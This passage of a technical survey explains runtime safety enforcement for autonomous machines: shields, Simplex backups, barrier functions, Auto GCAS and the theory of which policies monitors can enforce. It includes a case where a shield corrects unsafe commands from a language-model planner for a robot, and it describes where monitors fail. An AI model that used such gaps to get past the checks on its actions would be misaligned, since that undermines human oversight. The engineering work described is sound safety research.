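Shields can also correct commands that a language model produces. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap* (2026), apply one to a simulated four-legged robot. A person, or a second language model that acts as a planner, gives an instruction such as "Trot slowly and turn left". A translation model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns it into 17 bits that specify which feet touch the ground, the gait, the speed on a scale from 0 to 15, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope, wind and battery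 level. The shield checks the command against rules such as:

□(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

With 37 bits, each step has about 137 billion possible combinations of command and surroundings. The synthesis program therefore works with the conditions in the rules, such as whether the speed is above 3, instead of listing every combination. Rodríguez and Sánchez used this method for the shield, which only has to correct commands. They decided against computing the entire controller this way because real terrain is too complex for a small model.

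The evaluation covered four versions of the robot, each in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps (20 seconds). Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a person gave the instructions and 560 with the planner; with the shield, there were none. The shield needed about 0.095 ms of the 20 ms available per step. The paper gives an average of 3.6 ms per step for the translation model, which is hard to reconcile with the much longer times in the ROSClaw tests. A slower model would limit how often the robot receives new commands but would not slow the shield.

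The method guarantees zero violations, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. It doesn't show whether the rules keep the robot from falling. In tests with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted an average of 26 unstable moments per version without the shield, but they give no corresponding figure with it. The shield also made the robot more cautious, changing about 7% of the commands in those tests and lowering the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08 on the robot's scale.

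As in ROSClaw, the system can explain to the planner why it changed a command. In longer runs, these explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17. Some repeated proposals remained, so the robot still needed the shield.

### How the cost grows

The vehicle's grid has 60 states if it is 20 cells long. Adding one person who can stand anywhere on a 20 × 20-cell floor raises the number to 24,000. With two people it is 9.6 million, and with three, 3.84 billion. Könighofer and colleagues explain that this exponential growth limits shields computed in advance to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has the same limitation because it stores every state individually.

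Published computation times show that the number of states is not the only factor. The counts for Corsi and colleagues below follow from the size of their grid cells:

| Model | States | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues | 602 | under 1 s |
| Robot among obstacles, coarse grid, Corsi and colleagues | about 8,400 | 3 min 12 s |
| The same, medium grid | about 15,700 | 7 min 15 s |
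| The same, fine grid | about 35,000 | 19 min |
| Larger drone task, Heck and colleagues | about 87,000 | under 1 s |

The time reported for the drone task is so short because it covers only one calculation, the lowest achievable risk in each state. Corsi and colleagues had to build a grid model from equations of continuous motion and then solve hundreds of separate games. Some shields also need a lot of computation and memory while they run. For the smaller drone task, Heck and colleagues' absolute shield checked about 2,700 actions per second and used less than 2 MB of extra memory. The shield they built during operation checked about 700 per second and used 432 MB.

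A shield can avoid the large computation by looking only a few steps ahead while the machine is running. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a service robot in a corridor. Before the robot reaches the next junction, the shield calculates the risk of each possible turn over the next k steps. It does this only for junctions the robot reaches, so the method can handle large or changing buildings. But the robot may have to wait for the calculation to finish, and there is no upper limit on the wait. A short lookahead can also miss dangers. On the warehouse grid, the shield must look at least two steps ahead to detect that accelerating at d = 3 and v = 1 leads to a collision.

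### Adding obstacles during operation

A shield computed for one arrangement of racks is out of date as soon as someone moves a rack. Corsi and colleagues address this for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. On their coarsest grid, the area the robot can see has 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every possible arrangement would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Their dynamic shield requires solving only 400, one for each cell.

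When the robot detects obstacles, the program combines the corresponding shields and keeps only the actions they all permit. This can leave some states with no action. For example, one shield might permit only braking because of a rack ahead, while another forbids braking because of a forklift close behind. The program deletes such states and repeats the procedure from the safety game until nothing changes. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

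To protect the robot from obstacles it cannot yet see, the shield also treats everything beyond the visible area as blocked, so the robot always has a safe course within the area it knows. If a newly detected obstacle makes it impossible to compute a shield for the robot's current position, the previous shield stays in use. It remains valid as long as the obstacles do not move.

In 70 simulated tasks on each of the three grids, the robot had no collisions, as the method guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck. Updating the shield was up to five times as fast as recomputing it, but an update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 s. At 2 m/s, the warehouse vehicle would travel its stopping distance of 1.2 m in 0.6 s, so it would have to rely on the old shield or slow down while it waited for the new one.

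## Backup controllers and barrier functions for continuous motion

The speed and position of a real vehicle vary continuously, and a shield that divides them into ever finer cells soon requires a lot of computation. Engineers can avoid the grid if they can directly describe the states from which the machine can still stay safe. The Simplex architecture uses this description to decide when a backup controller must take over, while a barrier function uses it to limit each command.

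### The Simplex architecture

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers originally proposed Simplex to safely test new, complex controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. Simplex has a main controller, a backup controller and a decision module that chooses which of them controls the machine. The main controller, today often a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller is simple enough to analyse.

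Before the machine starts, engineers work out the backup's safe set, the states from which the backup can keep the constraint satisfied by itself. If the warehouse vehicle's backup only brakes in a straight line, its safe set is d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/4. The vehicle's own safe set may be larger, because it may still be able to steer around a rack when it is too close to stop.

In each control cycle, the architecture works as follows:

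1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module uses the plant model to predict the state at the start of the next cycle if the machine follows that command.
3. If the predicted state lies in the backup's safe set, the command goes to the motor and brakes.
4. If it does not, the backup takes over immediately, while the current state is still in the set.

If the vehicle starts in the safe set, every command that passes step 3 keeps it there. The backup therefore always takes over from a state it can handle, whatever the main controller commands.

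Suppose the vehicle drives towards a rack at 2 m/s and the decision module runs every 0.1 s. The scanner measures 2.1, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 m. The result depends on the switching rule:

| The backup takes over if | Distance at takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the predicted distance is below 1.2 m | 1.3 m | stops 0.1 m from the rack |
| the current distance is below 1.2 m | 1.1 m | hits the rack at about 0.6 m/s |
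| the predicted distance is below 2.0 m | 2.1 m | stops 0.9 m from the rack |

Checking the current distance fails because 1.3 m is still enough room to stop, so the module allows one more command. By the next reading, the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

The 2.0 m rule is safe but stops the vehicle earlier than necessary. Engineers might have to use it if their analysis of the backup is too rough to show that 1.2 m is enough. The main controller could then never turn at full speed into a side aisle 1.6 m before the rack, because the backup would stop the vehicle first. Giving the main controller information from the backup is one way to reduce such interruptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this to a limited extent.

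The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If the main controller resumed as soon as the vehicle re-entered the safe set, it might immediately cause another takeover, and the two controllers would keep alternating. Engineers therefore usually require the vehicle to be well inside the set first. A safe vehicle may still be unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that run-time protection for vehicles mainly checks for collisions and other local dangers, and usually does not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

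Another option is to mix the two controllers' commands and give the backup more weight as danger approaches. This avoids a sudden handover, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If the main controller steers left around a rack and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into it.

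### Reachability as a switching test

The table assumes exact measurements, so each command leads to one predicted state. When measurements are uncertain, the decision module must check every state the machine might reach, known as the reachable set, and switch to the backup if any of these states lies outside the backup's safe set.

Suppose the scanner measures 1.5 m with an error of up to 0.05 m, and the measured speed is 2.0 m/s with an error of up to 0.05 m/s. After 0.1 s, the worst case is a distance of 1.45 − 0.205 = 1.245 m at a speed of 2.05 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 0.205 + 2.05²/4 ≈ 1.256 m to stop, so the backup must take over at 1.5 m, one cycle earlier than with exact measurements.

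For a vehicle driving in a straight line, this calculation takes a few operations. When a machine turns, its reachable set can have a curved shape that is hard to store. Programs usually enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box, which includes some states the machine cannot reach. The next step of the calculation starts from the whole box, so the excess tends to grow, and the backup may take over because of a state the machine could not have reached. More exact shapes reduce this error but take longer to compute, and a decision module that misses its deadline provides no protection in that cycle.

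Jäger and colleagues compare several ways of dividing this work. Engineers can derive a formula in advance, as for the warehouse vehicle, or store a fixed safe set for the program to look up. Both are fast but can be too cautious. The program can instead prove during operation that the backup could recover from the predicted state. This gives the main controller more freedom, but the proof may take too long on a small on-board computer.

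### A barrier function for the vehicle

Simplex leaves the main controller's commands unchanged until it takes control away completely. A barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative inside a chosen safe region and negative outside it. A filter uses this function to limit each command so that h never falls below zero.

Let d be the distance to the rack, v the speed, u the acceleration and b = 2 m/s² the strongest braking. Ignoring the 0.1 s delay, the vehicle needs v²/(2b) to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

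h = d − v²/(2b) = d − v²/4

The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u. Differentiating h gives:

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)·u

The filter could wait until h reaches zero and then brake fully, but it is gentler to limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α, measured in units of 1/s, determines how quickly the vehicle may use up its spare distance. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero. If the inequality always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. Inserting dh/dt and solving for u, with v above zero, gives the limit:

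−v − (v/b)·u ≥ −α·h

u ≤ b·(α·h − v)/v

With α = 1 and v = 2 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance d | Spare distance h | Highest permitted u |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | 4.0 m | +2.0 m/s² |
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 0 |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | −1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

At 5 m the barrier would allow the vehicle to speed up, but the vehicle's separate speed limit of 2 m/s does not. At 3 m the vehicle may hold its speed, and closer than that it must brake.

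If the controller keeps commanding full speed as the vehicle approaches the rack from 3 m away, the filter brakes gently at first and never harder than about 1 m/s², half the brakes' maximum. After two seconds the vehicle is about 0.3 m from the rack and travelling at about 0.4 m/s. The filter commands harder braking if an obstacle suddenly appears close by.

A larger α lets the vehicle keep its speed for longer. With α = 4, it can hold 2 m/s until it is 1.5 m from the rack, but then has to brake much harder. With α = 0.5, it already has to brake at 1 m/s² when the rack is 3 m away.

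The filter should change the controller's command as little as possible. If the controller requests u_req, the filter chooses the u that solves this problem:

minimize (u − u_req)²

subject to u ≤ b·(α·h − v)/v and −b ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_max is the strongest acceleration the motor can produce. With a single input, the filter passes any request within the limits and replaces any other request with the nearest limit. At 1.5 m, it changes a request to hold speed into braking at 1.5 m/s², but passes a request to brake at 1.8 m/s² unchanged. If the vehicle can also steer, the filter has to compute both inputs together. For many machines, this means solving a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly.

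The formula divides by v, so it does not apply at a standstill. When v is zero, the original inequality places no limit on u, even if the vehicle is already touching the rack. Engineers must therefore add a rule that forbids driving forward in that position. They must also reserve extra distance for the delay, which the calculation above leaves out.

### Where the filter breaks down

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle can carry out the filter's command. Suppose an obstacle appears 1.5 m ahead at full speed, and a wet floor limits braking to 1 m/s². The filter requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s², which the vehicle cannot achieve, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. Once h is negative, the formula requires more than 2 m/s², so no command within the assumed limits satisfies it.

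Barriers can also conflict, as shields for a rack ahead and a forklift behind can. If the forklift's barrier function limits braking to 1 m/s² and the rack's requires at least 1.5 m/s², the optimization has no solution. Engineers have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority, or have the filter select the command that violates them least. Jäger and colleagues note that such failures can arise because the filter evaluates only the current moment. A command permitted now may leave no permitted command a second later.

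Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can also turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motion jerky and wears out motors and brakes. On the warehouse vehicle, the problem is worst at low speed. With α = 1, a scanner error of 2 cm changes the acceleration limit by 0.02 m/s² at a speed of 2 m/s, but by 0.4 m/s² at 0.1 m/s. Engineers can smooth the measurements, but this adds delay.

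The filter also needs a suitable h, and obvious choices may not work. If h is the distance d, then dh/dt is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Setting h = d − 0.5·v keeps the vehicle at least half a second's travel from the rack. Then dh/dt = −v − 0.5·u, and at h = 0 and 2 m/s the filter requires braking at 4 m/s², twice what the vehicle can do. The v²/(2b) term works because it comes from the braking calculation.

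A machine with many joints or complicated aerodynamics may not allow such a simple calculation. Jäger and colleagues call constructing a valid barrier function for nonlinear machines with limited inputs an open problem. If the inputs also affect the motion nonlinearly, the optimization becomes harder, and engineers may be unable to guarantee that it finishes within each control cycle.

### Barrier functions learned by neural networks

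Researchers also train neural networks to act as barrier functions, but the network must then be checked to ensure that it satisfies the required conditions in every relevant state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives three conditions. The function h must be non-negative in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones, and wherever it is non-negative, it must not fall faster than the permitted rate.

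The example is a satellite that approaches another in orbit while staying within a safe corridor. Its state consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. An existing verification tool needed 50 seconds to prove a small network correct and 253 seconds for one twice as deep. It found no answer within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. It rejected a network with 16 layers in 6 seconds, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove correctness.

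Henzinger and colleagues therefore check only the part of the state space that the satellite could soon reach. Their monitor uses the range of thrust the controller can command and needs no other information about how the controller works. At each step, it calculates a region containing every position and velocity the satellite could have over a set period. If this region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier function near the edge of the safe region. The barrier function is a neural network made of many linear pieces, and on each piece the conditions become simple inequalities. If an inequality fails, the monitor can trigger a backup.

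In 323 runs with the incorrect 16-layer network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the barrier function is wrong somewhere in the region the satellite might enter, so many of these runs may not have led to a violation. Looking further ahead finds more errors but also interrupts more runs that might have remained safe. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, compared with a control cycle of 100 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues warn that it may need longer near the edge of the safe region, where the satellite has the least time to react.

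### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft have used a backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for more than a decade. Auto GCAS, which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

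According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and starts a climb at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the manoeuvre begins at the last instant and that the pilot can override the system.

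The system has three requirements, in this order of priority:

1. It must do no harm. It may not push the aircraft or the pilot beyond their limits.
2. It must not interfere. Pilots have to be able to fly low, use weapons against targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. It must prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions comes last because unnecessary activations could distract or disorient a pilot and so create a danger of their own, as the FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* explains. The system does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that acting would help. A warehouse vehicle would normally stop when in doubt, because stopping rarely hurts anyone, whereas an aircraft's sudden 5 g climb can.

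Waiting until the last instant avoids unnecessary activations but requires precise predictions. According to Shapiro, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in development tests that ended in 2010. These tests show that the manoeuvre works reliably. How well they show that the system activates when it should, and only then, depends on how closely they matched the situations in which pilots crash.

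Official counts of the pilots and aircraft saved differ slightly. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary again cited at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

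Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22 fighters. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, a warning sounded 1,540 feet above the sea and the pilot recovered without automatic help. The F-22 also has a simpler trigger, a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. It does not adjust to the terrain, just as a fixed 1.2 m limit on the warehouse vehicle would not adjust to its speed.

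The US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers, and Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026). *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version that uses barrier functions and reports that, in simulations, it avoided the ground in 99.88% of cases with no unnecessary activations.

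### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by conventional methods, such as controllers based on machine learning. ASTM International, a standards organization, first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft in general. Its architecture resembles Simplex. A safety monitor observes the complex function, and if the aircraft is about to exceed a set limit, a switch gives control to a recovery function.

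The standard requires developers to define the limits that keep the aircraft safe and to show that the monitor reacts early enough for the recovery to succeed. They must also develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level of rigour that matches the severity of the hazard. The data these parts rely on need a similar level of assurance. Developers do not have to prove that the complex function is correct.

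On a warehouse vehicle, the same approach would put the strictest demands on the scanner, the decision module and the brakes. The route planner could be a neural network that the manufacturer updates every month, provided its commands always went through the switch.

### Simplex with a neural network

Nesti and colleagues built two machines on this principle. In both, the neural network and the safety functions ran on the same chip, but a hypervisor (a program that divides a computer into separate virtual ones) kept them apart. The network could not control the motors directly. It had to send its commands to the virtual computer running the safety functions, which determined whether to use them.

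One machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorized arm has to balance upright. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers approximated the backup's safe set by an ellipsoid, the states for which xᵀPx is less than 1, and chose the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The number xᵀPx serves as an index of instability. When the index reaches 1, the backup takes over. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the controllers from alternating.

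In one test, someone pushed the pendulum and the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network. The monitor can also switch if the network's commands arrive late. This is a real possibility because the longest measured time from sensing to receiving the network's command was 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle.

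The monitor checked only the current state, which is the same rule that makes the warehouse vehicle hit the rack. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because the computer had little spare computing time and because the ellipsoid covers only part of the true safe set, which leaves a margin. They also simulated starting from states along the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from every state they tested. This makes a failure unlikely but cannot rule one out, because they tested only a sample of the states.

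The other machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove through corridors at the researchers' laboratory. Its network set the speed and turning rate from three distances measured by a laser scanner, and a camera was used only to detect a QR code at the end of the course. The safety functions used only the scanner, and the monitor divided the area around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the rover to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue. The wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so the researchers determined the zones by experiment instead of calculating them.

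The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A simulated attack doubled the speeds the network commanded, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The monitor slowed the rover several times, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop.

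The attack result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nesti and colleagues had kept the side zones small to avoid unnecessary stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but that assumption did not hold under the attack. The rover got through in the run they report, but the tests at top speed covered only obstacles in front of it.

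### Several backups for a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues used Simplex to keep a delivery robot within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. Their backup controller steers towards a point further along the path. They selected two of 24 versions. One drives at 1.0 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster.

To find each backup's safe set, a program first identifies a small region around the path in which the robot is certain to settle. It then divides all other states into cells and calculates the reachable set from each one. It keeps a cell if every possible course from it stays within 1 m of the path and enters the small region. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to a limit. The program takes about 100 minutes for each version of the backup, but it runs before the robot starts.

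The safe set depends on how sharply the path bends, so the program stores a separate one for each range of curvature. During driving, the decision module combines only the sets for the curvatures on the path ahead, so bends elsewhere do not restrict the main controller on a straight stretch. The module allows a command if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state.

In simulations that used the same simple model as the analysis, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from its path. Predicting one control cycle (0.05 s) ahead was enough. With both backups available, a backup took over at an average of 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when only one was available, so the main controller had slightly more freedom.

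The physical robot behaved differently. The table combines the results for all the backups and for three circular paths on which the researchers injected faults:

| How far ahead the module predicted | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

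The model assumes that the robot reaches a commanded speed immediately and that its wheels do not slip. Neither is true of the real robot, so by the time the backup took over, the robot could already be outside the set from which recovery was certain. Predicting further ahead compensates by triggering the takeover earlier. But the researchers found the right prediction length by trial and error, so the proof for the model does not guarantee the same result on real pavement. They suggest including slip and motor delays in the analysis. Zheng and colleagues explicitly leave the calibration of such thresholds to testing.

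The final experiment used the system with a neural network trained to drive by imitating a person. The module predicted 0.6 s ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. Apart from brief activations at the start and finish, a backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail, but they show that it need not interrupt a competent controller often.

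Over more than 81,000 cycles on the physical robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds per cycle on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, out of 50 available. The researchers have not yet explained why the slowest cycle took almost 150 times as long as the average, and they recommend a formal timing analysis to establish how long a cycle can take.

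## Which constraints each mechanism can express and enforce

A backup controller that only brakes can keep the warehouse vehicle from hitting a rack, but it cannot bring a pallet to the loading dock. Better engineering can remove some such limits. Others follow from the information a mechanism has and the actions it can change, and computer scientists have proved several of these.

### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety properties

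Schneider analysed monitors that observe a single run and end it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. This leads to three restrictions:

- The monitor must judge each run by itself.
- It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the run might end first. If a finite beginning is unacceptable, all its continuations must be unacceptable too.
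- It must reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. "The vehicle eventually reaches the dock" does not meet them. However long the vehicle has been driving, it might still arrive, so the monitor never has a reason to intervene, and halting the vehicle would only guarantee failure. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

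There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the program. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Like any rule with a deadline, this is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait continues. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

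A ban on leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a camera and sends a status code to a server every minute. The code 7 leaks something about the images only if other images would have produced a different code, and a single run cannot show that. A monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property, such as "send nothing after the camera has been on", which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

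### Checking, monitoring and rewriting programs

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitors with program analysis and program rewriting, both of which happen before a program runs. They proved that analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs, those for which some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Whether a program eventually ends is undecidable, but whether it ends within 100 steps is decidable, because the program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and a checker can try every combination.

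With the same information, a monitor can enforce every decidable property that at least one program satisfies, because it can run the analysis that decides the property as soon as the program loads. It can also enforce properties that no analysis can decide, such as a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which the computer needs to start up. A program might write there only after a long calculation, and predicting whether an arbitrary program ever reaches that instruction is as hard as predicting whether it ever stops. The monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it can wait until the forbidden write is the next step.

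Hamlen and colleagues also found that Schneider's conditions admit some policies that monitors cannot enforce, because a monitor needs a way to intervene that does not itself violate the policy. For example, if a vehicle must lower its forks before it stops, a monitor that can only stop the vehicle may cause the violation it is supposed to prevent.

Rewriting can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and programs must behave exactly as they would if the file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with the run that would have happened without the file. The two might be equivalent without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to pause for an unlimited time. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without determining whether the program would have reacted to it. Programs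 that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. Similarly, an engineer could give the vehicle's status software a blank image instead of the camera's.

Another approach is to observe several runs together. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) describes a mechanism that does this for information-flow policies. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of traces rather than on each trace separately. For the vehicle, engineers might run copies of the status software on different images and compare the codes they produce before sending one.

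Hamlen and colleagues point out that an advance check can be the better engineering choice even though monitors are more powerful in theory. An advance check does not slow the program down, and it finds a violation before there is anything to undo. A monitor may find the same violation late, and only in some runs. But some rules that an advance check could enforce are much simpler to monitor, which leaves less room for mistakes. The theoretical comparison also assumes that both mechanisms have the same information. If the checker has the source code and the monitor has only the compiled program, each may be able to enforce policies the other cannot.

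### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more policies than one that can only end the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* models such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a sequence of actions, let the program continue as if they had taken effect, and release them once the sequence is certain to comply.

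This method can enforce some liveness properties. For example, a policy might require every program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The automaton holds back all the program's actions until the program performs the audit. If it never does, no action takes effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the policy.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any "renewal property" that allows a program to do nothing, provided that an algorithm can check whether a finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly if infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. Renewal properties include all safety properties, but not every useful liveness property. For example, suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens file 1, opens file 2, closes 1, reopens 1, closes 2, reopens 2, and so on. The program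 closes each file after every time it opens it, but at least one file is always open, so the automaton can never safely release the actions it is holding back.

The method also works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply. Driving commands are even less suitable, because if a monitor held back "drive forward", the wheel sensors would show that the vehicle had not moved, and if the monitor released the command ten seconds later, someone might be standing in front of the vehicle.

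### Commands a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe

Schneider's deadline example shows that a monitor has no control over some events. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this into the theory by dividing events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
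- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units, unless the system stops first.

Both are safety properties. The monitor can enforce the first because it observes the failure and the clock, and can refuse the login. It cannot enforce the second because a clock tick completes the violation, and the monitor cannot stop the clock.

Basin and colleagues show that a monitor able to end a run can enforce a constraint if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. An algorithm must be able to determine whether a finite beginning of a run can still lead to an acceptable run. The empty run must also be acceptable.

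A vehicle's monitor can observe a pedestrian's step but cannot control it. It cannot enforce "no person is ever within 0.5 m of the vehicle", because the person may close the gap. It can enforce "send no drive command while a person is within 1.2 m", because only a command can violate that rule. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a theory of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, safeguards similarly enforce a policy on which actions the system may take, but do not guarantee that the world stays in a particular state.

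Momentum also makes part of the vehicle's own motion uncontrollable. The vehicle can hit a rack well after the last command that could have prevented it, so the rule "no contact with a rack" fails the conditions of Basin and colleagues. A shield instead enforces a stricter rule that only a command can break: "take only actions that are certain to keep the vehicle in the safe set".

Some mechanisms can also cause events. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies run-time enforcement to European data-protection law, labels each event as observable, suppressable, causable or a combination of these. A mechanism that can't enforce a deadline by refusing actions can sometimes enforce it by causing the required response itself. On the vehicle, the monitor can enforce "apply the brakes within 0.1 s of detecting a person" if it has its own connection to the brakes. It still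 can't enforce "a worker presses the reset button within a minute", because it can't make the worker press the button.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* applies this kind of editing to a simulated car with a faulty cruise controller. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another car that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and must always stay more than 10 m away. Without enforcement it eventually comes too close. The enforcer permits acceleration only if the gap is at least 100 m, and makes four changes:

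| Time | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | accelerate | delay until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 5.22 s | none | insert "hold speed", because the gap has fallen below 100 m |
| 9.00 s | accelerate | suppress |
| 10.67 s | none | insert "slow down" |

Two of these interventions occur between the controller's one-second clock ticks, when a monitor that only filtered commands would have had no command to block. The example is easy because the car in front never brakes.

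### Shields that enforce progress

Schneider's limit applies to monitors without information about possible futures. A shield has a plant model, so it can enforce more constraints. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses rules in a restricted form of temporal logic. Its shield blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop that never reaches one of its goals. On the warehouse vehicle, such a shield could block entry to a one-way circuit with no exit to the dock.

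The vehicle may avoid every trap and still never drive to the dock. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a shield for controllers that choose each action at random from a set of weighted options. The shield keeps a record of the run so far and shifts the weights towards actions that lead to the goal. Engineers can adjust the strength of this shift during operation, for example to send a robot to its charging station more urgently when its battery is low. If the shift is small, the robot can stay close to the highest reward its original task allows, under conditions specified in the paper.

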